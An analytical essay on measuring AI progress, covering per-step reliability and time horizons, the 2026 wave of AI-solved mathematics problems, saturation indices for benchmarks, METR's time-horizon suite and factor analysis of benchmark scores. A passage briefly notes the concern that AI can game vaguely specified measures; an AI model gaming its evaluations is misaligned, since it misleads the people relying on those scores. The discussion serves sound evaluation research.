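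The same arithmetic affects an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. At 99.9%, that rises to 693 steps. If each step takes a person five minutes, the time horizon goes from about six hours to about 58. Each additional nine of reliability multiplies the time horizon by about ten, so even adding nines at a steady pace makes it grow exponentially.

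All of this assumes that steps fail independently and that nobody repairs a failure. An agent that is 99% reliable per step but notices and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes is effectively 99.9% reliable, so it finishes the 100-step job about 90% of the time. But an agent that has misunderstood its instructions will probably check its work against the same misunderstanding. Self-correction works best when something outside the agent, such as a test or a proof checker, can detect the mistake. Failures can also cluster in a few jobs. If an AI fails every step of one job in a hundred and no steps of the others, its average reliability per step is still 99%, but it finishes 99% of jobs.

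### Learning many rare tasks at once

Rare tasks are much less of an obstacle if AI doesn't have to learn each type separately. If an AI has learned the 237,000 most common types, it covers 90% of tasks. If it can also do four out of five tasks of types it has never seen, it covers 98% without any further training.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that advances in AI spread beyond the tasks they were developed for. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he notes that researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also proved good at generating text and images. Developers first worked on reasoning models using school mathematics and simple programming, and the models then became useful in many other fields. Patel also describes a study of public training datasets from 2019 to 2026 that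 he ran with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. They found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better architectures did. The data had improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. This suggests that progress did not depend on specialists adding one occupation at a time.

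Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel replies to, objects that someone has to turn each vague goal into a measure that AI can't game, and that this is most of the work. Patel answers that some measures suit any kind of AI, such as how fast it masters a video game it has never seen. That seems right for general ability, but it doesn't show how to grade a video edit. Patel concedes that GPT-6 "can't be my video editor", even though it solves famous mathematical problems, and he thinks AI is still worse than people at almost everything. So models have not mastered the long tail of tasks all at once, though each generation has handled more of it.

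### The wave of solved mathematics problems in 2026

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of whether the last, hardest tasks take longest to solve, because generations of experts have tried and failed to solve them. Early in 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt said in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that models "have not really succeeded in solving problems where creativity is required". In May, *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search* (2026) reported that an AI agent had solved 9 (less than 3%) of 353 open problems from the collection left by Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars each.

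Progress then became much faster. On August 1, Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, described ten results from an early version of OpenAI's Astra. Each result cost less than $2,000 and addressed a problem whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. On October 6, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the AI fully solved 63% of these and special cases of another 27%. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

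*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) provides the best overall measure of the wave. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, then counts how many of the top ones mathematicians or AI have resolved, and when. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. The pace rose more than sixtyfold, from less than one a year.

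Ranking problems by mentions relies on what mathematicians chose to write about, mostly before AI could solve any of the problems. This avoids much of the selection effect in benchmarks built around the abilities of current models, but it favors famous problems over obscure ones that may be just as hard. Other lists give different proportions. ProofAtlas, a website about open problems, has language models compare problems in pairs and judge which is more important. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October release included proofs for 90 of the site's top 500, or 18%. Progress can also be hard to see in such lists. *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (ProofAtlas, 2026) keeps resolved problems from earlier editions separately, and none of the 500 entries in its October 6 edition has the status "solved".

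The count also depends on who gets credit for a solution. djbinder describes a wave of problems solved either by AI or by people with heavy AI assistance. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* counts a problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas were unambiguously the AI's, and it excluded one solution because its authors couldn't separate their reasoning from the AI's. This distinction matters for judging how independent AI has become, but much less for judging how long the remaining hard problems will last. The evidence on that second question is strong, because a set of problems that had barely shrunk in three decades shrank by a third in half a year.

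### How far other work resembles mathematics

The wave is good evidence against the claim that harder problems must take longer, but much weaker evidence about rare tasks, because the 100 most-discussed problems in mathematics are far from obscure. The October release is a little more informative because it covers so many areas. The mathematician Roman Sauer, writing in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), was stunned to find a favorite technique of his in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Such transfer would help AI with rare tasks, though here it happened within one subject.

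Answers are also easier to check in mathematics than in most work. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and got results on 372, or 9%. An AI that completed only 9% of the payrolls it attempted would be useless, but a failed attempt at a proof wastes only computing time, because an AI has to find a valid proof only once. Of the October results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People caught errors in some of the others. By October 10, Leech and colleagues had counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 that had needed repairs.

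With a reliable checker, an AI can add nines of reliability by making more attempts. If it finds a valid proof on one attempt in ten, and its attempts are independent, it has a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 attempts, 99% in 44 and 99.9% in 66. Each nine takes the same amount of work, as in Karpathy's march, but the attempts can run side by side, and the October results took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing each. Attempts aren't fully independent in practice, and the model got no result on more than 3,600 of the problems it was given.

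Checking also helps keep errors from compounding. One of the October results is a 199-page proof about the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, and Lean has verified it. If a proof of that length has 2,000 steps, a system that got each one right 99% of the time and never went back to fix mistakes would complete it correctly about twice in a billion tries. The agents in the May study also relied on checking, and even the basic one alternated between writing a proof and having Lean check it. Software with good automated tests offers some of the same protection, but negotiations and hiring decisions don't.

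The problems were also well defined before the AI started. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a $1 million award, without that ability. He also says progress has leaned toward the most easily verified parts of mathematics, such as finding counterexamples. The figures don't support his example. Only 21% of the October results are counterexamples, and among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder finds that they make up about a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. AI is also proving general statements, though people have mostly supplied them.

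Solving such problems hasn't yet changed much outside mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of the October results, though he had no doubt that some would follow once people understood the new ideas.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Patel thinks mathematics matters to the rest of the tail mainly because AI research resembles it. Laboratories want training to be more efficient and models to score better, and they can measure both without a new theory. In this view, AI next needs to get good at AI research rather than video editing, because better AI research produces systems that can learn video editing.

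There is some evidence that this has begun. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes an 11-week study of research at Anthropic by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other laboratories.

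These rates make a large difference to the last ten percent. If the last ten benchmarks in the toy case need nine years of work at the old pace, as much as all the earlier ones combined, they take a little over eight years at 1.1 times that pace, about six and a half at 1.4 times, and four and a half at twice. If the pace started at its old level and doubled every year, they would take less than three.

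METR should have seen diminishing returns if the remaining work were getting harder faster than AI was speeding it up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns and no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't examine most of the basis for this finding. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so the doubling may not apply to the vaguer tasks that make up much of the tail. A later METR study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

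Researchers who take these issues seriously disagree about how long the remaining tasks will stay unsolved. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, leading to AI more competent than any human expert, at over 50%, while Ege Erdil puts it at about 20%. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store by next year, yet his median date for full automation is 2040.

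## Surveys of how many benchmarks are used up

The toy example of 90 benchmarks passed out of 100 assumes that the count of 90 is known. In surveys of real benchmarks, estimates of how many are used up range from a handful to about half, mainly because definitions of "used up" differ.

The largest survey, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022), covers 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. It found that a large fraction quickly came close to saturation. The paper appeared three weeks before ChatGPT. Judged by the share of benchmarks used up, AI would already have looked close to AGI then, when it was far less capable than it is now.

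In the preprint, Ott and colleagues show that benchmark scores can follow several patterns. Scores kept rising on ImageNet, an image benchmark, and levelled off on UCF101, a set of video clips of human actions. On PROTEINS, a protein-classification benchmark, they stayed flat for a while and then jumped. So a benchmark may not be used up just because its scores have stopped rising.

A chart from the statistics website Our World in Data has done much to spread the idea that AI is beating benchmarks faster and faster. Each benchmark has its own line, with AI's first score set at −100 and human performance at zero. The lines for handwriting and speech recognition took many years to reach zero, while those for newer tests took only a few. The chart shows when AI passed each human baseline but doesn't measure saturation. It also covers only a few well-known tests, so it can't show what share of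 all benchmarks is saturated.

### Sixty text benchmarks

The most thorough attempt to measure saturation is by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They started with the 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 reports that large AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and searched highly cited papers for more. They kept text-only benchmarks with public documentation, clear scoring and reasonably current leaderboards. Those from the developers' reports also had to appear in at least five reports. They then added some benchmarks to fill gaps, such as multilingual tests, which brought the total to 60. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and top five scores.

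By their measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, and 14 of those were in the very high group.

These figures do not represent benchmarks in general, because the five-report rule favors tests that developers have worked on for years and the restriction to text leaves out the visual tasks on which AI has tended to be weaker. The figures are also old for this field. The example leaderboards in Akhtar and colleagues' paper stop at models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, so some of the 31 less saturated benchmarks have probably been used up since.

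### Working out the saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its scores can no longer reliably separate the best models. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the gap that chance could produce. For example, if the best model scores 90% on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 88%, the index compares that two-point gap with the gap chance could produce on a test of that size.

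1. The gap between them is 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02.
2. The index doesn't use all 10,000 questions. By default it takes the square root, which gives an effective sample of 100.
3. The standard error of the gap (roughly, how far chance would typically move it) is √(0.90 × 0.10 / 100 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 100), or about 0.044.
4. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives R = 0.02 / 0.044, or about 0.45.
5. The index is exp(−R²), which comes to about 0.82.

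An index near 1 means that chance could easily explain the gap, and an index near 0 means that the models clearly differ. Akhtar and colleagues label 0.7 and above "high" and 0.9 and above "very high", so this test would count as used up.

With the same models and scores, the result depends almost entirely on step 2. If all 10,000 questions count, the standard error falls to 0.0044, R rises to about 4.5, and the index is about one in a billion, which means the test is not saturated at all. If the effective sample is a single question, the index is 0.998.

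Akhtar and colleagues shrink the sample because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with full counts the very large ones would hardly ever register as saturated. A very large test can detect small differences, but more questions don't remove errors that come from the answer key or the test setup. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its own results with those in HELM, a public collection of scores, and found substantially different scores and even different rankings on some benchmarks. Some discount for size is therefore reasonable, but the square root is a convention that sampling theory doesn't call for.

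The choice also matters for real benchmarks. For the five that Akhtar and colleagues work through, the table shows the index recalculated with every question counted.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth model | Index by default | Index if every question counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | 0.0002 |
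| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | under 0.0001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | under 0.0001 |

Three of the five are highly saturated by default. With every question counted, only LiveBench is, and only just.

### The ranking is stable and the count is not

To check how sensitive the index is to their choices, Akhtar and colleagues recalculated it with the top three models instead of the top five, with an effective sample of one, and with every question counted. The ranking of benchmarks from most to least saturated changed little, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order.

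The labels, which have five levels from "very low" to "very high", changed much more. Only 48% of benchmarks kept their level when the comparison used three models, 23% when the effective sample was one, and 18% (11 of the 60) when every question counted. The 23% is 14 benchmarks, the same number that were "very high" under the default settings, which is what would happen if an effective sample of one put all 60 in the top level.

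The index is a reasonable guide to which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but the total of 29 depends on a setting with no single right value. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* uses a different definition and finds far fewer. It counts a benchmark as saturated if the top model leads the median model by less than 5% of the possible score range. Only four qualified, including BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and IMDB, a set of film reviews to classify. Few benchmarks will meet this standard if the comparison includes weak models, because they pull the median down.

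### Ties below the ceiling

Models can also tie at a score well short of the maximum. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and reserve "saturation" for ties near the maximum. Their index can't distinguish the two because it uses the best score so far in place of the maximum. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, yet its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation, but LiveBench is still one of the 14 benchmarks in their "very high" group.

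Something similar happened with GPQA, a set of graduate science questions. In the survey's data, the top model scored 87.7% and the fifth 82.9%, giving an index of about 0.8. By September 2026 the best score was above 95%. A forecaster who took the high index to mean that scores could not improve further would have failed to predict that the error rate would fall by more than half.

The leading models therefore score close together on the 29 benchmarks. Some unknown smaller number of these benchmarks are near their ceilings. The 29 is also not a count of benchmarks AI has passed, because Akhtar and colleagues deliberately leave human baselines out of their definition. None of these numbers can be used as the 90 in the toy case.

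### Age, size and hidden questions

Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated: 55% of those more than five years old were, compared with 43% of those released within the past two years. The trend was not statistically significant. In a regression that included many properties, age and test size were the most consistent predictors. Part of the effect of size comes from the index formula, which gives a longer test a lower index for the same scores.

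Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that keeping test questions private doesn't prevent saturation, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show much. Four benchmarks picked at random from the 60 would all avoid high saturation about 6% of the time, so even if none of the private ones had been highly saturated, that would not have been strong evidence that privacy works. Their evidence on answer formats is better. They compared 28 multiple-choice or similar benchmarks with 31 open-ended ones and found no meaningful difference in saturation.

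Benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of about the same age, so expert writing may delay saturation. Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI as an example, describing it as unsaturated despite long exposure. That description was out of date within a year. The first version of ARC-AGI has since saturated, and the best AI score on the second is above 95%.

### Progress that pass/fail scores hide

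Most benchmarks for AI agents score each attempt as a pass or a fail. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) argue that this scoring causes much of the benchmarks' saturation, and that the tasks can still provide plenty of information about agents.

Dong and colleagues' clearest case is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests that have no single right answer and give better programs higher scores. By contest score, the ten best models fall into three statistically distinct groups. Dong and colleagues then rescored the same runs as pass/fail, passing any that matched the median human contestant. Five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, and the top ten became indistinguishable. Nearly half of all runs had beaten the median human, but pass/fail scoring gives no credit for the margin.

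The usual remedy for a used-up benchmark is a harder test. Dong and colleagues raised the pass mark to the level of each contest's winner, which separated the newest models into two groups. But with that pass mark, 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every contest, so nobody could have used it to track those models' progress.

They recommend graded scores instead. On a logarithmic scale, a run gets 0 for matching some baseline, 1 for matching the human or expert reference, and up to 3 for going beyond it. For example, if the reference solution makes a program twice as fast, an AI that makes it four times as fast scores 2, and one that makes it eight times as fast scores 3.

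Graded scores also revealed large differences on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Dong and colleagues reran 13 tasks whose tests measured a quantity, such as running time, but reported only pass or fail. Three of the four models tied on pass/fail. On one task, all three passed every time, but Claude Opus 5 achieved a median speedup of 10.9 times, compared with 1.3 times for the other two.

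Graded scores don't help on every benchmark. On MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning contests, pass/fail scores already separated the top models, and graded scores were no better. Only 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks have a suitable quantity to measure, and none of the 30 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, which consists of software bugs to fix, have one. The top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified solve between 76% and 80% of the tasks and are statistically tied, so they have stagnated in Akhtar and colleagues' sense. Errors in the benchmark's tests are larger than the gaps between neighboring agents.

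Pass/fail scoring does little harm when someone only counts human baselines passed, but it matters more for extrapolation, because AI could go from slightly better than the median contestant to far better with no change in the count. Developers' own reports are not much help in tracking such gains. Dong and colleagues examined 57 reports accompanying new flagship models and found that only about a third of the agent results could be compared with those for the same company's previous flagship. The rest differed in the benchmark, its version, the tasks included or the software around the model.

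### What a failed benchmark can rule out

The strongest use of unsolved benchmarks is to show that AGI has not arrived. One failure on a task that an AGI would have to manage is enough, so an unsolved benchmark sets an upper limit on what AI can currently do.

Developers use the same reasoning in their safety policies. They treat a model's failure on a test of a dangerous ability as a reason to think it is safe to release. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on the relevant tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out the ability to automate research. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and they said no.

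The ceiling holds only if the AI itself is responsible for the failure. GPT-5.6's low first score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, was partly due to the test settings. Faulty questions can also make the ceiling too low. On bAbI, a set of simple questions about short stories, the instructions ask for a single word, but *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* notes that 52 of the 1,000 items expect a two-step route as the answer. A model that follows the instructions therefore can't score above 94.8%.

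Once AI passes the last available test, no unsolved test remains to show that it falls short of AGI. A perfect record is evidence of AGI, though not proof, and the evidence is stronger when a lesser system would be less likely to pass the same tests. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a new system is an AGI, and is sure that an AGI would pass everything on the list. If a lesser system would also pass everything half the time, a perfect record raises the chance to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5), or 18%. If a lesser system would do so only 5% of the time, the chance rises to 69%. The number of tests doesn't settle which figure is right, because a hundred similar tests may be little harder to pass than ten, while a few very different ones could rule out most lesser systems.

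### METR's time horizon

METR's time-horizon suite is the best-known attempt to keep a benchmark from being used up as AI improves. METR proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) to express AI's abilities in human terms. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes 50% of the time. It isn't how long the model can work on its own, because AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

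The method is set out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve for the chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer. In simplified form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

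Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

A model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length might complete every task on half its attempts, or complete half the tasks every time and never complete the rest. METR found a mixture of the two in GPT-5. On tasks of between one and a half and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and was inconsistent on the others.

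A time horizon has an advantage over a count of benchmarks because it has no fixed maximum. But METR can only measure it with tasks that the model sometimes fails. If a model completes nearly every task in the suite, many different curves fit the results, and they give different task lengths at which success would drop to 50%.

### Running out of long tasks

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. With the new tasks, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

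The improvement was short-lived. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about a week later and succeeded on more than 80% of the suite. METR put its time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), although other accounts put the upper end at 60. The top of Cotra's range is about 12 times the bottom, which equals about 13 months of progress if time horizons double every 3.6 months, as recent estimates suggest. METR still had good evidence that Opus 4.6 could do many tasks of several hours, but it had largely lost the ability to set an upper limit, because the same results were compatible with a model that could do more than a week's work. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged suite nearly saturated.

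Small decisions in the analysis also began to matter more. When METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, its time horizon estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for earlier language models changed less.

By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of its 228 tasks were that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had scored "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR described this as "the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks".

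The trend in time horizons is much less uncertain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and allowed for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Opus 4.6, that would mean anything from about five hours to 28. A forecaster who extrapolates to AGI needs both the rate of progress and the current level.

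It is also unclear whether each doubling of the time horizon represents the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 26 models and found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from two minutes to 30. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This easy stretch may partly explain why earlier time horizons rose so rapidly, but it can't explain gains above 30 minutes.

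### Longer tasks and tasks of judgment

On November 20, 2026, METR published a new version of the suite with much longer tasks (Kinniment et al., 2026), and the exponential trend has continued on them. Drawing on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February would grow to about 46 by September, when Astra appeared. This fits well with the estimate of a working week, considering how uncertain the 12-hour estimate was and that METR changed the tasks in between.

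AI had used up the old suite without becoming an AGI. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* had raised this possibility, because the suite measures only coding, which laboratories focus on disproportionately. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Even if a figure of 40 hours were accurate for software, AI might be able to do only a few minutes of some work in law or management.

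The update also includes tasks that depend on judgment, and AI did much worse on them. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks reveal a limit to AI's abilities, which the coding tasks had nearly stopped doing. The limit may not last long, and it is harder to measure precisely because METR has no program that can tell whether a new test is useful, so its researchers have to read each one.

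## Whether scores on different benchmarks rise together

The best statistical argument for counting benchmarks is that AI models which do well on one tend to do well on the others. If a single ability drives most of the scores, the choice of benchmarks matters less, because almost any list will rank the models in a similar order. Each newly solved benchmark would then be a sign that this ability has grown, and perhaps that models have improved on untested tasks too.

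Scores on different benchmarks rise together. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that both benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. Pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, agreed almost as well (0.68) as pairs from the same category (0.79).

### How much one factor explains

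People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman used the letter g for whatever the tests have in common. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that in psychology "general intelligence" refers to correlations between abilities, not simply to the number of abilities. A benchmark count is only a number of passes, so using it to measure general capability also requires evidence that the scores are correlated.

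Factor analysis estimates how much of the variation in a table of scores a few hidden quantities could explain. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 models and ten popular benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variance in scores between models, and every benchmark had a loading of more than 0.76 on it (1 would mean that the benchmark measured nothing else). *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found almost 70% for a different collection of scores. Krakauer got 90%, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks. Burnham used a more varied set of benchmarks in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, and the largest factor explained about half of the variance.

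Some of the spread in these figures comes from the number of benchmarks used. Even if five tests were unrelated, the largest factor would explain at least 20% of the variance, because only five factors share the total. With 30 tests, the minimum is about 3%. Explaining half the variance across many different benchmarks may therefore be more impressive than explaining 90% across five. But many models in Burnham's data had missing scores, which he filled in from similar models, and this probably made the benchmarks appear to agree a little more than they do.

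Researchers also disagree about how many smaller factors there are. A common check is to compare each factor with those found in random data of the same size. Only one factor passed this check in the study of 156 models, but up to three did in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. The *ADELE technical blog* describes a similar disagreement from 2023, when Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling) and Ilić found one. It attributes the difference to the tests and models each study sampled. Factor analysis can't detect an ability that none of the benchmarks measure, however important it is.

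### Newer models are better at almost everything

Much of the correlation between benchmark scores comes from comparing models of very different ages. METR's time-horizon data, for example, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and Epoch AI notes that models so far apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary rise together among children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age, although neither causes the other.

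Scores on different benchmarks can be much less correlated when the models are of similar quality. Krakauer found a correlation near zero between HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions in many subjects. Strong models' scores bunch near the top of HumanEval, so the low correlation may be due more to that benchmark than to programming in general.

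The correlation over time is still useful to a forecaster. It shows that developers have been improving many abilities at once, and that next year's models will probably beat today's on most benchmarks. But it doesn't explain why the abilities improve together.

### What the second factor captures

Burnham's second factor was only borderline significant. Models with high scores on it did well at operating computers and other tasks that take many actions, but badly at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Burnham named the factor "Claudiness". He thinks it reflects Anthropic's focus on agents that write code.

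He uses this to separate two explanations for the common factor. In what he calls the "deep" world, improving one underlying ability makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, many unrelated abilities rise together only because customers want all of them and developers work on each one. Both would produce much the same benchmark scores, but only in the deep world would a model improve at tasks nobody had worked on.

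Burnham sees Claudiness as a little evidence for the contingent world, since Claude's strength at coding didn't make it exceptional at advanced mathematics. He thinks developers' heavy spending on specialized training data is stronger evidence, though they might buy such data even if the training carried over well to other tasks. The history of AI contains evidence for both sides. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else, while early language models were trained only to predict the next word and still beat specialized systems at many language tasks.

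Leading models still differ in their relative strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports separate ratings for the two fields on a common scale. OpenAI's Astra had a record rating of 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

### Item response theory

Those ratings come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which adapts a method from educational testing called item response theory. A raw mark treats all questions alike, so 60% on an easy exam looks the same as 60% on a hard one. Item response theory estimates the ability of each person and the difficulty of each question together, using one scale for both. In its simplest form:

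chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73% if ability is one unit higher, 88% at two units and 95% at three. It is 27% if ability is one unit lower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to whole benchmarks, using a model's percentage score in place of the chance of success. They also gave each benchmark a slope:

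score = 1 / (1 + e^−(slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A benchmark with a steep slope has tasks of similar difficulty, so a small gain in capability takes models from failing most of them to passing most of them. Benchmarks with a wider range of difficulty have shallower slopes and can compare models over a longer period.

The formula makes it possible to compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose that an old model scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a medium one, while a new model scores 88% on the medium benchmark and 27% on a hard one. If all slopes are 1:

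1. The old model is one unit above the easy benchmark and one unit below the medium one, so the medium benchmark is two units harder than the easy one.
2. The new model is two units above the medium benchmark, so it is three units more capable than the old model.
3. The new model is one unit below the hard benchmark, which is therefore three units harder than the medium one and five units harder than the easy one.

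Neither model was tested on both the easy and the hard benchmark, but the medium one connects them. Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, looking for the values that best fit 1,324 known scores. Those scores cover less than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, because few models have been tested on most of the benchmarks.

### How well the index works

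A formula that gives each model a single capability number predicts benchmark scores fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores. Capability also predicted METR's time horizons. When Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of the models that METR had measured and checked it on the rest, capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. This is some of the best evidence that combining benchmarks captures something beyond the benchmarks themselves, although METR's tasks also come from software and related fields.

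The index has the faults of its benchmarks. Ho and colleagues say that their set probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would also make it count about twice as much, both in the index and in a plain count, although the questions would be the same.

The difficulty of new benchmarks is especially uncertain. When almost every model scores near zero, the formula can't distinguish a benchmark that is slightly out of reach from one that is far out of reach, and Ho and colleagues warn that it tends to overestimate the difficulty. Their late-2025 ranking of the most difficult benchmarks included FrontierMath Tier 4. Less than a year later, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98% on it.

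### The current frontier

Epoch AI scales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, with no maximum. According to Epoch AI's analysis of data from September 1, 2026, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year.

Astra's overall score of 166 was almost exactly on this trend, which stood at 165.3 in the first week of September. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by late October Astra shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.1 tied at 166. If the trend holds, the best model at the start of 2027 will score about 170, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176.

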